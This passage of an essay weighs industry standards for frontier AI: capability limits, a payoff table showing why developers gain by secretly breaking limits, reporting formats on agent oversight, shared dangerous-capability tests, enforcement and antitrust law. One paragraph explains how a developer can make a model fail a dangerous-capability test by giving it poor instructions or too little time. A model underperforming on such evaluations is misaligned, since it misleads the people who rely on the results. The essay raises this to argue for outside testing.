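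Some capability indexes show no similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis, offered on 5 December, that the discrepancy arises because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Whatever the cause, a limit based on loss and one based on an index could give developers very different deadlines.

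### When a firm gains by breaking ranks

A carrier standard and a capability limit create different incentives. The table gives invented annual profits, in billions of dollars, for two rival firms. In the middle column, the firms are deciding whether to build tools for a common carrier, and in the last column, they are AI developers deciding whether to keep to a capability limit.

| | Carrier standard | Capability limit |
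|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one complies | 2 for that firm, 3 for its rival | 1 for that firm, 9 for its rival |
| Neither complies | 3 each | 3 each |

A firm whose rival uses the common carrier earns $6 billion by using it too and $3 billion by refusing, so it has no reason to cheat. Customers would also notice at once if a pod did not fit. Under the capability limit, a developer whose rival complies earns $6 billion by complying and $9 billion by secretly exceeding the limit. If the rival breaks the limit, the developer earns $1 billion by complying and $3 billion by breaking it too. Each developer does better by breaking the limit whatever the other does, so both end up with $3 billion instead of $6 billion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) correctly calls this a prisoner's dilemma, while George was only partly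 right to apply the term to 450mm suppliers.

Verification can change the result even without a fine. Suppose the developers expect to compete for three years, and either will abandon the limit if it discovers that the other has cheated. A developer that complies throughout earns $18 billion. One that cheats earns $9 billion a year until its rival finds out and $3 billion a year afterwards, for a total of 9 + 6t billion dollars if discovery takes t years. If discovery takes six months, cheating earns $12 billion, which is less than complying earns. Cheating is more profitable only if it stays hidden for more than 18 months.

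This calculation assumes that the honest developer can catch up. If a short lead lets one company's models take over most of its research, the lead may become permanent, in which case discovering the violation later will not help. Inspectors would then have to detect a forbidden training run while it was still under way.

The payoffs also leave out a developer's fear of its own models. A company would comply without inspectors if its expected loss from breaking the limit were more than $3 billion. OpenAI's pause in September suggests that such fears have some influence. But OpenAI can't know whether every rival shares them, and outside checks would let a cautious company comply without having to guess.

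Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, prefers limits on computing power, which inspectors could partly verify by counting chips. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus thinks perplexity is a better guide than computing power, because much of the recent progress comes from using the same chips more efficiently. A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce, but developers could make increasingly capable models without exceeding it.

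### Reports and test methods

A common reporting format would require much less of developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a possible starting point. It covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The format would need definitions as precise as those in SEMI's E10. Otherwise, one company could count an agent's action as overseen because a log existed, while another counted only actions that someone had reviewed.

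Once rivals report in this way, readers may think worse of a developer that stays silent. For example, four developers might oversee 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of their agents' actions. If none of them reports, readers might assume the average of 60% for all four. The best developer gains by publishing, which lowers the average for the other three to 50%. The developer at 70% then gains by publishing too, and eventually only the worst stays silent, so readers can infer that it is the worst.

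Something like this may have happened with the loss data. OpenAI published its scores on 22 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same, and Anthropic published its curve 12 days later. The argument fails if a company can invent its numbers, so auditors would still have to check some of them. It also fails if publishing gives rivals useful information, which is why Anthropic redacted much of METR's report on its research.

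A common test method falls between a reporting format and a limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. If 20% succeed without the model and 30% with it, one developer could report an increase of ten percentage points and another an increase of 50%. A common method would specify how to calculate the increase, as well as the novices' training, the time they get and the version of the model they use.

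Developers would benefit from adopting the method because they could share costs and customers could compare results. But once its rivals comply, a company can still gain by testing less thoroughly. A supplier in an I300I demonstration had to make its tool work to get a good result. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer gets a good result when the model fails the task, and it can cause that failure by giving the model poor instructions or too little time. This is a strong reason to have outsiders run the tests, as METR did for four companies early in 2026.

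### Who could refuse a model

The chipmakers in I300I and Selete made about 77% of the world's chip sales, and each would have paid for a badly fitting tool itself. AI developers have many more customers, and those customers would not bear most of the harm a dangerous model could cause. A bank may insist on a model that protects its data, but it has little reason to reject a more capable model that would also help someone else make a weapon. Customers also have no say over models that a developer uses only internally, and a capability limit may matter most for those models.

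Cloud companies have more direct leverage, because they rent out computing power and sell access to models. They could refuse to host any model that hasn't had an outside evaluation. But Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three develop their own models, so they would be enforcing rules against companies they have invested in or compete with.

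Since January 2026, standard policy wording from the data company Verisk has let American insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, ties insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. This gives businesses a financial reason to comply, much as chipmakers' orders gave suppliers a reason to follow the 300mm standards. Insurers are less likely to enforce limits on catastrophic risk, because a policy that pays out at most $50 million costs the insurer no more in a $100 billion disaster than in a $50 million accident.

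Governments have leverage over AI companies as both buyers and regulators, but they sometimes use it to seek fewer safeguards. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its contractual bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department moved to label it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

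The EU's AI Act comes closest to what the chipmakers could do. Besides imposing fines, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power covers sales in a market few developers would want to lose, so it could support a common test method. It would be much less useful against a model that a company trains and uses only in California.

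### What antitrust law allows

Competitors run little legal risk when they agree on a voluntary reporting format or test method. American courts normally weigh the benefits of such standards against any harm to competition, and the cooperative research laws that protected I300I can limit damages. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard is normally lawful if anyone can take part in writing it, the process is transparent, nobody has to comply and access is on fair terms.

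A binding limit on capability is riskier, because rivals would agree not to sell, or even build, a better product. It resembles the agreement not to open a 300mm fab before 2000, which the research laws would not have protected. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against one another on price and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court did not accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

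AI developers could argue that their limit addresses a danger in the product, as many lawful safety standards do. No American court appears to have ruled on such an agreement, and the risk of triple damages might deter even companies that would win in court.

A European case from the car industry suggests where competition law might draw the line on agreements between rivals. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. The Commission did not object to the companies' common design for the filler neck of the tank that held the cleaning fluid, which was a shared interface like the load port in chipmaking. But the carmakers' agreement on emissions held back a cleaner technology, whereas a limit agreed by AI developers would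 hold back a more dangerous one, and EU law can exempt an agreement whose benefits to consumers outweigh the restriction.

Since 2025, developers and their employees have asked for more coordination of this kind. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called for shared safety principles and ways to reduce racing, and compared them to building codes and fire standards. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees asked the US government the following month to help build the tools for a slowdown. Altman links the perplexity proposal to the White House accord, in which companies agreed to establish standards.

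The accord alone would not protect developers, because the Supreme Court held in 1940, in a case about oil companies that bought up surplus petrol, that informal approval by officials gives no immunity from antitrust law. Developers have safer routes. They may jointly ask Congress to impose a limit, since American law protects petitioning, and obeying the resulting law would not be a conspiracy. They can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, though its answer does not bind private plaintiffs. The Defense Production Act also gives an antitrust defence to companies that join a voluntary agreement the government sponsors for national defence. The government used this provision in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies, but a president would have to decide that limits on AI qualified.

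An outside evaluator would also reduce the legal risk. Developers could show their training records to the evaluator, which would tell rivals only whether each company had kept to the limit, without revealing its methods or plans.

### Immature tests, large companies and China

Critics worry that a standard could make developers keep using a poor test. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned in early 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role that safety policies gave them. Tests also become outdated quickly. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much higher than 93%, and companies have stopped reporting their results.

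A standard for how to report test results would stay useful longer than one that required a particular benchmark such as MMLU, which would now be a useless requirement. It could require each developer to state how long it tested a model, what tools the model had and who ran the test. Evaluators would choose the questions and replace them regularly. SEMI's chairman expected to revise the 300mm standards every three years, and AI developers would probably have to revise theirs every few months. Poor measures would be a bigger problem for a standard that limited capabilities, because they would decide which models companies could build.

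Others see the proposals as regulatory capture, in which large companies seek rules that shut out open models and smaller rivals. Paul Roetzer of the AI education company SmarterX replies that this cannot be the whole explanation, because the companies seem genuinely worried about controlling their models. Which companies benefit depends on the standard. A $5 million evaluation is 5% of a $100 million budget but 0.05% of a $10 billion one, so required tests favour large companies unless the rules exempt weaker models. A limit does the opposite at first, because a company at 0.70 has to stop while one at 0.85 can keep going.

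That could also make the leaders reluctant to sign, as Chiang advised TSMC against 450mm wafers because the change would help its larger competitors. Steel companies have used a safety standard in the way critics fear. In 1980 they recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the American electrical code and to vote against plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that they could be liable under antitrust law. SEMI's rule of one vote per company would have made this tactic much harder.

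Getting Chinese developers to adopt a shared standard would be harder. If American companies wrote a reporting format or test method by themselves, Chinese companies could still adopt it later, as some Japanese chipmakers did with FOUPs, but they would be more likely to adopt one they had helped write. They would not need to join an American consortium to do so. Japanese companies refused to join I300I but worked on the same standards through SEMI.

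A limit on AI models would not work this way, because the companies that complied would lose ground to any capable developer outside it. Stein-Perlman adds that research would continue under such a limit, and that China could end the slowdown by stealing the results. Better security would reduce that risk but would not make Chinese companies follow the limit. The US and Chinese governments would probably have to agree on the limit and find a way to inspect each other's large data centres, which no industry standards body could do for them.
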